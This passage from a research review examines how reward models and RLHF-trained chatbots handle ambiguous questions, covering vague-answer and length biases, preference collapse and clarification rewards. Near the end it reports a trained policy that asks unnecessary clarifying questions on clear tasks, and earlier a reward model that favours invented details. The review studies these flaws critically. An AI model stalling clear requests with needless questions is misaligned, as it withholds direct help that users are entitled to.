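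One question in the test asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discusses particular types of model and training on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer has headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with almost no substance under them. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher. Format may account for some of that difference, because the vague answer looks like a list and the specific one is in prose.

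Breadth is another possible explanation. GPT-4o was instructed to touch briefly on a wider range of aspects in the vague version and to cover the most relevant aspect in more depth in the specific version. The vague answers were therefore broader as well as less substantial. A reward model that rewards breadth would score them higher, and it might score a multi-reading answer higher for the same reason. The answer "A well-known performer voiced the snake, and many viewers remember the part fondly" is vague in a different way, because it covers no more ground than the Holloway answer.

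The researchers chose questions that call for a precise answer, so that a preference for vagueness would clearly be a fault. On an ambiguous prompt, a vague answer is occasionally the least bad option. The experiment shows that reward models can give vague answers higher scores even when vagueness doesn't help anybody, but it can't show how they score a vague answer against a precise one that may be based on the wrong reading.

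To reduce the preference for vague answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues made 1,000 new training pairs, each ranking the original winner above a vague rewrite of the original loser. After training on these pairs, the reward models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people about 23 points less often, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed. If the vague rewrites were also broader than the winning answers, a reward model could learn from them to give broad answers to ambiguous prompts lower scores, including the two-film answer.

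### Disliking doubt but not vagueness

Reward models give lower scores to "I'm not sure" but higher scores to vague answers, although people use both to avoid committing themselves. A reward model responds to the text, and the two are worded differently. "I'm not sure" is a short, recognisable phrase that openly admits a weakness, while a vague answer can be fluent and confident throughout. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to lower the score for errors and admissions of doubt, but not for a lack of information.

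A reward model could therefore have both tendencies, but no study has shown both in the same model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, not the later Skywork-Reward-V2 models that marked down "I'm not entirely sure".

One result suggests that the later models may treat vagueness differently. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters on questions about plausible events that had never happened. They had language models add specific but false details to the answers. The reward model scored the versions with invented details 2.52 points higher on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred them in only 16% of comparisons. If the reward model also scores specific details higher on ambiguous prompts, a detailed answer to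 one reading could easily outscore a vague one.

### Length and formatting

A multi-reading answer is nearly always longer than a committed answer to the same prompt, and it is often formatted as a list. A reward model that favours length or lists would raise its score whether or not the extra readings were useful, and one that penalises length would lower it.

The difference in length can be large. Fu and colleagues measured length in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. A small Qwen model averaged 162 tokens when they asked it to analyse a topic in a single paragraph. After they trained it to cover several perspectives, its final summaries averaged 327. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced 897 tokens when the prompt explicitly asked for many perspectives. Some of the difference comes from the single-paragraph instruction, and covering several views on a question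 of opinion probably takes more text than naming a second performer.

Some reward models favour long answers and others can penalise them. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. Fein and colleagues found that four newer models penalised correct maths solutions for being long. The same multi-reading answer could therefore gain points from one reward model and lose points from another simply because of its length.

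People also disagree about length. The reported agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority. This fits the finding that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Such low agreement makes the 33.7% an unreliable standard.

List formatting had a stronger effect, and people also preferred lists. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, close to the human rate, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of the training data, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list. As with doubtful wording, a moderate preference in the labels seems to have become a strong one in the scores, although the training pairs also differed in many other ways.

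The effect of lists can also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on their Skywork model. Only bold text raised scores on 512 varied prompts, but lists also raised them on 64 requests for how-to guides. A list of two readings might therefore earn extra points if a user asks how to remove a stain without naming the fabric, but not if they ask who voiced a snake.

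These effects make the CoCoNot result harder to interpret, because an answer that covers several readings is probably much longer than a clarifying question and more likely to contain a list. Length was one of the features on which LLM judges differed most from human preferences, so some of the gap between 8.48 and 6.94 may be a reward for length.

A fair test would hold length and format constant. We could compare the two-film answer with "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and he also voiced Winnie the Pooh." Their second clauses are about the same length, but only the two-film answer helps people who meant the 2016 film. If a reward model scored them equally, it would give no credit for the second reading. Researchers could produce many such pairs by adapting the double rewriting of Bharadwaj and colleagues. A language model would expand a committed answer to cover a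 second reading, then rewrite the result to cover only the first reading at the same length.

### Trained reward models and ambiguous prompts

Benchmarks for reward models test related cases but don't answer this question. RewardBench 2's Ties subset contains questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well by scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, with smaller differences among the correct answers than between correct and wrong. On the Jungle Book question, this would mean similar scores for Holloway and Johansson and a much lower one for a performer who was in neither film.

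A good result on Ties would count against the third premise, because it would show that a reward model can avoid firmly preferring one valid answer over another. But the rainbow question isn't ambiguous. Anyone who asks it will be happy with "red" or "blue", while "Scarlett Johansson" is useless to someone who meant the 1967 film. Ties also contains only committed answers, so it can't show whether a reward model would score an answer that covers both films above or below an answer that covers only one.

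There is hardly any evidence on answers that commit to one reading and state the assumption behind it. The nearest comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched automatically for features that their reward model favoured and an LLM judge did not. One candidate was a section of notes in Python code comments that lists the code's assumptions and the unusual inputs it can handle. It was one of 17 candidates that passed validation, of which only 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge in the final test. An assumption about what data a program will receive also differs from an assumption about what the user meant.

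No published study seems to have compared a trained reward model's scores for a committed answer and a multi-reading answer to the same ambiguous prompt while controlling for length. The table shows what researchers have measured for each form of answer, and an empty cell means there seems to be no direct result.

| Form of answer | Prompts in the test | Result with LLM judges | Result with trained reward models |
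|---|---|---|---|
| Committed answer | Six underspecified WildBench prompts | Direct answers beat clarifying questions on five, but at least one winner acknowledged the ambiguity | |
| Committed answer with a stated assumption | | | |
| Multi-reading answer | Underspecified CoCoNot prompts | Average of 8.48 out of 10 | |
| Clarifying question | Underspecified CoCoNot prompts; six from WildBench | Average of 6.94 out of 10 on CoCoNot; lost on five of six in WildBench | |
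| Vague answer | Clear research questions | Chosen over specific answers more often than people chose them | Chosen over specific answers about 61% of the time; over 50% disagreement with people |
| Committed answer with an expression of doubt | Clear factual and maths questions | | Usually scored lower than the same answer without it |

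## What policies trained on these scores do with ambiguous prompts

According to the fifth premise, the policy learns the reward model's preference and so commits to one reading. A formula gives a fully trained policy's answers for any set of scores, and it shows how much those answers depend on the labels and on the model the policy started as. It is harder to tell whether reward training explains why real chatbots commit to one reading, because other stages of their training could have the same effect.

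### From scores to answers

In the reinforcement learning stage, developers maximise the policy's average score minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the policy's answers. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that score − β log(new probability/old probability) must be the same for every answer, so

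new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where we scale the results to add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use this formula to study how a policy's answers can come to differ from what raters prefer.

Suppose the starting model answers the Jungle Book question with the Holloway answer 50% of the time, the Johansson answer 25%, the two-film answer 15%, and the clarifying question and the vague answer 5% each. We use the five answers' Borda counts as scores, with either majority labels or all labels. Let β be 0.1. With majority labels, the Holloway answer has a weight of 0.5 × e^10, or about 11,013, and the two-film answer has a weight of 0.15 × e^7.5, or about 271. The five weights total about 11,293, so the trained policy gives the Holloway answer 97.5% of the time. The table shows the other results,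 including those for a β of 0.5.

| Answer | Start | Majority labels, β = 0.1 | All labels, β = 0.1 | Majority labels, β = 0.5 | All labels, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway | 50% | 97.5% | 40.8% | 76.4% | 53.4% |
| Johansson | 25% | under 0.1% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 17.9% |
| Two-film | 15% | 2.4% | 54.8% | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| Clarifying question | 5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Vague | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

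With β at 0.1, majority labels nearly eliminate the two-film answer, while keeping every label makes it the most common one. If a wrong answer is useless but harmless, the starting model's answers have an average value of 0.57. Training raises this to 0.61 with majority labels, mainly because the policy drops the Johansson answer, and to 0.76 with all labels.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and weakens both effects. With all labels, the policy gives the two-film answer more often than the Holloway answer only if β is below about 0.125. Above that, it still names Holloway alone most often, even though the reward model gives the two-film answer a higher score.

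The same can happen with majority labels from random panels of five, where the Borda counts were 0.68 for the Holloway answer and 0.75 for the two-film answer. At a β of 0.1, the policy would give the Holloway answer about 61% of the time and the two-film answer about 37%. So a chatbot that usually commits to one reading may have learned from a reward model that scores hedging higher.

The starting shares also limit how much training can raise an answer's share. If the starting model covered both films 1% of the time and gave the Holloway answer 64% of the time, training on all labels would raise the two-film answer to 6%. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever its score, because the formula multiplies by the starting probability.

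These percentages are only illustrative. The theorem about Borda counts gives the order of the scores but not their size, and the policy depends on score/β. With the 0.57 margin from the Bradley-Terry model fitted earlier to the all-label win rates, a β of 0.1 would make the two-film answer about 90 times as common as the Holloway answer. Real policies also stop short of the optimum, and they can't adjust the answers to one question independently because they share parameters across all prompts.

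### When one answer crowds out the rest

Xiao and colleagues imagine a prompt where 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. An accurate reward model would score that answer slightly higher. If developers maximised the score without a penalty, the policy would give that answer every time, and the other 49% of raters would have no influence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training methods, presents the same result as an argument for keeping the penalty. Both papers call the loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

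The penalty doesn't prevent this when β is small. Consider only the Holloway and Johansson answers, and a reward model that has learned the 60/40 split exactly, with a margin of 0.41. The starting model gives odds of 2 to 1 for Holloway. At a β of 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, so Holloway gets 75%. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies them by 1.5 ten times, so Holloway gets 99%. A policy can therefore commit almost completely to one film even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate the preference, in which case the third premise of the causal argument is unnecessary.

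Even at a β of 1, the policy matches the reward model's proportions only if both answers are equally likely under the starting model. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to a prompt from Llama 2 7B, one was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predictions were more even. They suspect that length is a cause, because a language model multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which makes any particular long answer very improbable. An answer that covers several readings, such as the two-film answer, can still be common even if each exact wording is rare, because the probabilities of its many possible wordings add up.

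Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy's proportions match the reward model's. In their tests with Llama 2 7B, this reduced a measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. Matching makes sense if a chatbot should reflect how opinions are distributed, but it doesn't help with the Jungle Book question. A policy that answered "Sterling Holloway" 60% of the time and "Scarlett Johansson" 40% of the time would answer about the right film for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of askers, compared with 60% if it always answered "Sterling Holloway".

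A user who sees only one reply doesn't benefit from variety across many replies. A single reply that contains both names would help, and a policy that always gave that reply would also have collapsed. Training with the all-label scores leads to this policy as β approaches zero. Whether collapse hurts users therefore depends on which answer has the highest score.

### What chatbots do with ambiguous questions

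*Knowing but Not Showing* compares how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they act on it. It uses 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real search queries, of which 575 had several readings and 425 had one. Ten older models, the most recent being GPT-4.1, answered each question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then checked whether each answer contained a clarifying question. The table shows the results when the models had no retrieved documents.

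| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
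| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

Most of the models called the majority of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. The paper concludes that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it. The second column weakens this conclusion, because GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous and Qwen2.5 14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. A chatbot that asked for clarification whenever it suspected ambiguity would annoy many people whose questions were clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and was the only model that asked noticeably more often when a question was ambiguous.

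The results show that the models rarely asked clarifying questions, but they don't show whether the models committed to one reading. GPT-5 nano was instructed to count any reply with a substantive answer as an answer, so a reply that covered both films would have received the same label as "Sterling Holloway". Its labels also contradict each other. For GPT-4.1, it labeled 99.5% of replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question, and none as refusals, but only 91.7% as answers with no question or refusal.

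*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) came closer to measuring silent commitment. The study paired 142 factual questions with versions that left out the main thing each question referred to. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

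The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. Of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing. The user therefore got an answer with no such warning in about 63% of the incomplete cases. The researchers searched for these warnings by string matching, so they may have missed some unusual wordings.

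The five models asked or declined at similar rates, from 31.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 35.9% for Qwen3-Next. They differed more in how often their attempted answers were wrong. Gemma 3 missed the expected answer in 60.0% of its attempts on incomplete questions, and Nemotron in 43.5%. Across all models, the error rate was 52.0% for incomplete questions and 39.1% for complete ones. An answer that would be right for a different chief counts as an error, so the higher rate for incomplete questions includes cases where the model knew the facts but guessed the wrong meaning.

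Most of these guesses contained no expression of doubt. Phrases such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Models differed in how often they used such phrases, which were absent from 82.5% of Nemotron's wrong answers and 60.8% of Gemma 4's.

These five models asked for clarification far more often than the ten older ones. That could reflect progress or a difference in the questions, because "this chief" is visibly incomplete, while nothing in the wording of the Jungle Book question shows that there is a second film. The models also couldn't answer many of the incomplete prompts by covering each reading, since there are too many chiefs, for example, to list.

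### Which stage of training makes the difference

Neither study tested why the models behave this way. *Knowing but Not Showing* attributes this to reward training, arguing that models learn not to point out ambiguity they detect when doing so earns no reward, but it examined only finished models. Finding the cause requires comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training.

In an early comparison of this kind, Zhou and colleagues studied the wording of three GPT-3 models: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Base and chat versions of Llama 2 showed a similar shift, but the chat versions had gone through both supervised training and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two. These models date from 2023 or earlier,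 and expressing doubt is different from mentioning a second film.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied clarifying questions in conversations between people seeking and giving emotional support. They had language models write the supporter's next message. Human supporters asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on example conversations, then on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO aims at the same optimum as the formula above but doesn't use a separate reward model. It treats β log(new probability/old probability) as the score and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the labels.

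The researchers saved ten versions of the model during each stage and measured whether it asked for clarification at the same points as the human supporters. Supervised training had no clear effect on this agreement. During DPO, agreement declined as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78. The model didn't ask less often overall, which weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence for the causal argument. It asked for clarification in 0.47% of messages after supervised training and 0.93% after DPO, with margins of error nearly as large as the rates.

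Shaikh and colleagues also found that 13.77% of chosen responses in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. If there were as many chosen responses as rejected ones, 43% of the responses with a question were chosen. That is a stronger bias than the one against doubtful wording in Zhou and colleagues' datasets, but the count includes every kind of question, and the preferences were synthetic. In Llama models trained on human preferences, the combined frequency of clarifying, asking follow-up questions and acknowledging what the other person said fell by 7.0% after reinforcement learning with a reward model and by 12.1% after DPO.

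Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a different pattern with Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each training stage. The benchmark credits a model for abstaining from a definitive answer, which includes asking a question, adding caveats and answering only part of the question. Supervised training and DPO improved abstention over the Llama 3.1 base model in most categories, but performance fell sharply at the supervised stage on questions whose background information lacks a key detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example conversations contained too few such prompts.

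This is evidence against blaming preference training in general. The Jungle Book question fits better in the benchmark's category for questions where the user's intent is unclear, which the paper doesn't single out as an exception. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is enough to detect a sharp drop but may miss small ones.

Abstention fell again in Tülu's last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program checks these answers, so there are no raters to disagree about what a question means. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a related trend in the same model family on 22,267 trivia questions. Confident errors made up 3.83% of the final model's answers, about 14 times the base model's rate and 37% more than after DPO. The questions weren't chosen for ambiguity, but a model that becomes more certain of one answer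 may be less likely to mention a second. Reward training can therefore favour definite answers even if the first four premises are all false.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how the variety of a model's answers changes during post-training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

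| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. The Think model learned from example answers by just two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider a likely reason it lost more at that stage. The Instruct model learned from a broader set and lost more variety to DPO, perhaps because it had more left to lose. Stopping the Think model from writing out its reasoning didn't restore the variety, so the loss comes from the trained model and not from the format of its replies.

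The experiment shows that supervised training can greatly narrow a model's answers, and later training starts from the resulting shares. As with preference collapse, though, these figures don't measure commitment to one reading, since a policy that named both films in every reply would also have little variety.

None of these studies isolates the reward model's effect on the form of a policy's answers. Researchers could do so by training two policies from the same supervised model, one with a reward model based on majority labels and one with a reward model based on all labels. If the causal argument is right, the first policy should commit to one reading of an ambiguous prompt more often than the second, and the gap should shrink as the KL penalty coefficient β grows.

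### Other pressures towards a single answer

Example answers in supervised training are the most plausible alternative cause, but they can also teach the opposite habit. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama and Qwen models failed completely on ambiguous queries but reached high accuracy after training on examples of clarification. The models in *AQuA* chose a suitable strategy for ambiguous questions about images more than 73% of the time after supervised training alone. Reinforcement learning with a reward for choosing the right strategy then made them better on the more ambiguous questions but a little worse on slightly ambiguous ones.

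These results show that supervised training can change the habit, but not that it created the habit in commercial chatbots. The two causes could reinforce each other, because the same scores add few two-film answers when the starting model rarely gives them. A developer who changed only the labels might see little improvement and wrongly conclude that the labels didn't matter.

Sadi and colleagues cite an argument that benchmarks also encourage guessing when they reward only correct answers, because admitting uncertainty earns no points. On such a benchmark, "Sterling Holloway" would score 1 if the answer key uses the 1967 film and 0 if it uses the 2016 film, while "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?" would score 0 either way. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses, even if no reward model prefers it.

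Sadi and colleagues' own scoring shows how easily this can happen. Under their rules, a request for missing information counted as abstaining, but the two raters marked many such requests as wrong answers. Both raters gave the same mistaken label to all 19 of these replies in the part of the data they both scored. Before analysing the results, the researchers corrected 247 labels, nearly all for incomplete questions. The raters compared replies with an answer key, which ordinary preference raters don't have. Still, if people studying incomplete questions can treat a clarifying question as an error, raters with no such interest may too, and their high agreement would hide the problem.

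The instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation also affect its answers. Sadi and colleagues told their models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have made them less likely to add an assumption or a second reading. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, supplying retrieved documents cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous prompts from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Each model was the same in both conditions, so training alone can't explain the difference.

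Instructions can also push the other way. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when not to give a definite answer, and it made models abstain more often without many unnecessary abstentions. Shaikh and colleagues had less success when they told GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11%, but clarifying questions in only 1.2%, up from zero. It rarely asked those clarifying questions where a human supporter would have.

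## What changes when each reading is scored separately

Some researchers have changed the training reward so that a reply earns credit for each intended answer it serves. If policies trained this way ask more questions or cover more readings, the reward can affect how a chatbot handles ambiguity. But as with supervised training, changing the habit of committing to one reading doesn't show what caused it.

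### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi, who suspected that raters undervalue clarifying questions because they never see the next turn, tested a remedy they call double-turn preferences. It gives a clarifying question credit for the answers that follow it:

1. Take a question with several accepted answers and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. Have language models write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
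3. For each clarifying question, have a simulator model that knows what each user wants write that user's reply.
4. Have an answering model read each reply and give a final answer.
5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who get exactly the answer they wanted, and the direct answer by the share of users it satisfies on its own.
6. Rank the candidates, with ties going to the direct answer, and train the policy on the resulting preference pairs with DPO.

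The Jungle Book question has two accepted answers and so two simulated users. "Sterling Holloway" satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?" scores 1 if the answering model can give the right name for each film. If it can do so only for the 1967 film, the question scores 0.5 and loses the tie with the direct answer. "Do you mean the python?" also scores 0.5 and loses, because both users give the same reply and then get the same name. The labels therefore favour a question only when the answering model can use the replies to satisfy more users than a direct answer would.

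With one user per answer, the ranking ignores how common each reading is. If 95% of askers meant the 1967 film, the question about the films would still win by 1 to 0.5. Five users split 60/40 would give Holloway a more realistic 0.6, but the tie rule would still be the only penalty for asking. At 95/5 the question would win by 1 to 0.95, although we found earlier that the burden of an extra turn can easily outweigh a 0.05 advantage.

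The researchers trained three base models on NQ-Open and AmbigQA questions, then tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. They measured F1, which combines recall (the share of accepted answers that the system gives) with precision (the share of its answers that are accepted). The table shows F1, from 0 to 100, across all 1,960 questions.

| Policy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
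|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, supervised training | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by a reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, supervised training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

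The reward model in the third row is Starling, which learned from 3.8 million ordinary preferences between single replies. Double-turn labels beat it by 4.4 to 5.6 points, a gain the paper reports as 4–5%. Both policies trained on the same candidate questions and differed only in how those questions were ranked, so the gap shows that Starling is poor at picking useful questions. But Starling only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so we don't know whether it would have ranked a good question below a direct answer.

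The last two rows are closer to the fifth premise because these policies could either ask or answer. Training on double-turn labels made all three policies ask for clarification more often. Compared with supervised training alone, the rate rose from about 12% of the questions to about 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3, and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. But the experiment can't show that ordinary labels would have lowered the rate, because it didn't include a matching policy trained on ordinary preferences between asking and answering.

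It is less clear that the policies asked about the right questions. The paper reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in deciding when to ask. With Llama 2, the policy was 61.9% accurate at recognising when it should answer directly, meaning that the question was clear and its own answer was correct. Two rival methods scored 60.1% and 57.7%. But the policy's choices matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate and 59.0% for the better rival. A policy that always asked would have scored 59.8%, the share of test questions that are ambiguous. Zhang, Knox and Choi point out that their policy still had the highest F1 of these methods, and that it avoids asking when it couldn't use the reply. That is a fair defence, though its F1 was only 0.9 points above random choice.

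The results on clear questions also suggest that the simulated users were too helpful. Always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's F1 on clear questions from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was nothing to clarify. The paper takes this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulator had access to the answer, and the researchers removed only replies that contained it outright, so other replies could have included hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

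### Credit for every valid answer

To train its lists of interpretations and answers, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses a reward that depends on whether the question has one valid answer or several:

- reward on an ambiguous question = valid answers found / all valid answers
- reward on a clear question = valid answers found / all answers given

The reward measures recall, the share of valid answers that the list includes, and precision, the share of listed answers that are valid. For database queries, a program checks whether an answer produces the right result. Answers in ordinary language get partial credit for words they share with a valid answer. Each answer in the list can match only one valid answer, so repeating an answer, such as "Sterling Holloway", earns no extra credit.

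The table scores three replies to the Jungle Book question and to a clear version of it that names the 1967 film.

| Reply | Ambiguous question (recall) | Clear question (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway | 0.5 | 1 |
| Holloway and Johansson | 1 | 0.5 |
| Holloway, Johansson and a name from a film that doesn't exist | 1 | 0.33 |

Unlike a Borda count, these scores don't depend on which other replies are in the pool, and no rater has to prefer the two-film answer to one about their own film. A weakness, shown in the third row, is that an answer to an ambiguous question loses no points for including an invented reading.

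The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and Ambrosia contains requests that the model must turn into database queries. They compared the trained policy with the same model given only instructions to look for ambiguity, and with a version given supervised training.

| Dataset | Training | Valid answers found, ambiguous questions | Found all valid answers, ambiguous questions | Precision, clear questions |
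|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Instructions only | 62.3% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Abg-CoQA | Supervised | 48.1% | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| Abg-CoQA | Recall and precision rewards | 78.1% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Ambrosia | Instructions only | 22.5% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Ambrosia | Supervised | 68.5% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Ambrosia | Recall and precision rewards | 82.4% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

On Abg-CoQA, supervised training made the model more likely to commit to one answer. Most questions in that dataset are clear, and the paper reports that the model overfitted to them even after the researchers rebalanced the data. This fits the suspicion that example answers can teach a model to commit without any reward model. Training the same starting model with the recall reward made it less likely to do so. The comparison isn't exact, because the supervised model gave answers without interpretations on this dataset. On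 a third dataset, AmbiQT, which neither model had trained on, the model trained with the recall reward found every valid query for 49.1% of questions, compared with 9.1% for the supervised model.

All the versions had instructions to consider several readings, so the experiment shows that a reward can make a model much better at covering readings when asked. A chatbot without such instructions might respond differently.

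Invented readings were common. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, the rewarded policy included the right answer 90.9% of the time but had a precision of 40.7%, so many replies must have contained at least two answers to a question with only one. Precision was almost the same before training, so the precision reward seems to have had no effect here. One likely reason is that the researchers used three ambiguous examples for every clear one, which gave the recall reward most of the influence. On Ambrosia, where a program could check each query, precision rose from 18.8% to 74.7%.

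According to the paper, giving too many interpretations is better than silently committing to one when safety is at stake. An unnecessary line in an answer about a film does little harm, but an unnecessary database query takes longer to read and may leave the user unsure which query to run.

Fu and colleagues used a similar reward for questions of opinion. It adds together the share of reference perspectives that a reply covers, the share of the reply's own perspectives that are distinct from each other, and a small bonus for correct formatting. On a test of how well replies express the reference perspectives, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 16.6 before training and 46.7 after it. The untrained model averaged only 27.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. The distinctness term discourages repetition but not invented perspectives, which can be as distinct as real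 ones. The result is only a parallel to the ambiguous case, because the perspectives are different opinions and not different interpretations of the question.

### Rewarding the question itself

Training can also reward good clarifying questions as the policy asks them. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built a benchmark, AskBench, from exam questions with known answers. For the AskMind half of the benchmark, a language model removes details that determine the answer and lists them. For the other half, it adds false claims that the policy should correct. An LLM judge plays the user and reveals a missing detail only if the policy asks for it.

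The same set-up supplies rewards for training:

| Turn | What the policy does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

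If we treat the Jungle Book question as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" with one detail removed, "Which film do you mean?" earns 1.0 and "Which character do you mean?" loses 0.8. Committing to one reading with "Sterling Holloway" as a first reply loses 2.0, and so does covering both films, because the judge only distinguishes between asking and answering.

After training, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of AskMind dialogues, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The gain in accuracy probably overstates the value of asking, since the Qwen model also got better at complete questions. Its accuracy on the original questions, averaged over the four exams that AskMind draws on, rose from about 56% to 74%. The increase in dialogues where it obtained every detail is better evidence that the reward changed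 how it asks. However, the same judge model gave the rewards in training, played the user and graded the test, so the Qwen model may have adapted to that judge's quirks. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the final grades with other judges and found them stable, but they didn't analyse how sensitive the results are to the judgments on earlier turns.

The policy also asked clarifying questions when it didn't need to. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for AI agents, it asked on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%. But it answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, while the untrained model answered all of them directly. A second policy, trained on the questions with false claims, answered half of the clear tasks directly. Every rate the paper reports for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear tasks, and the exact percentages mean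 little.

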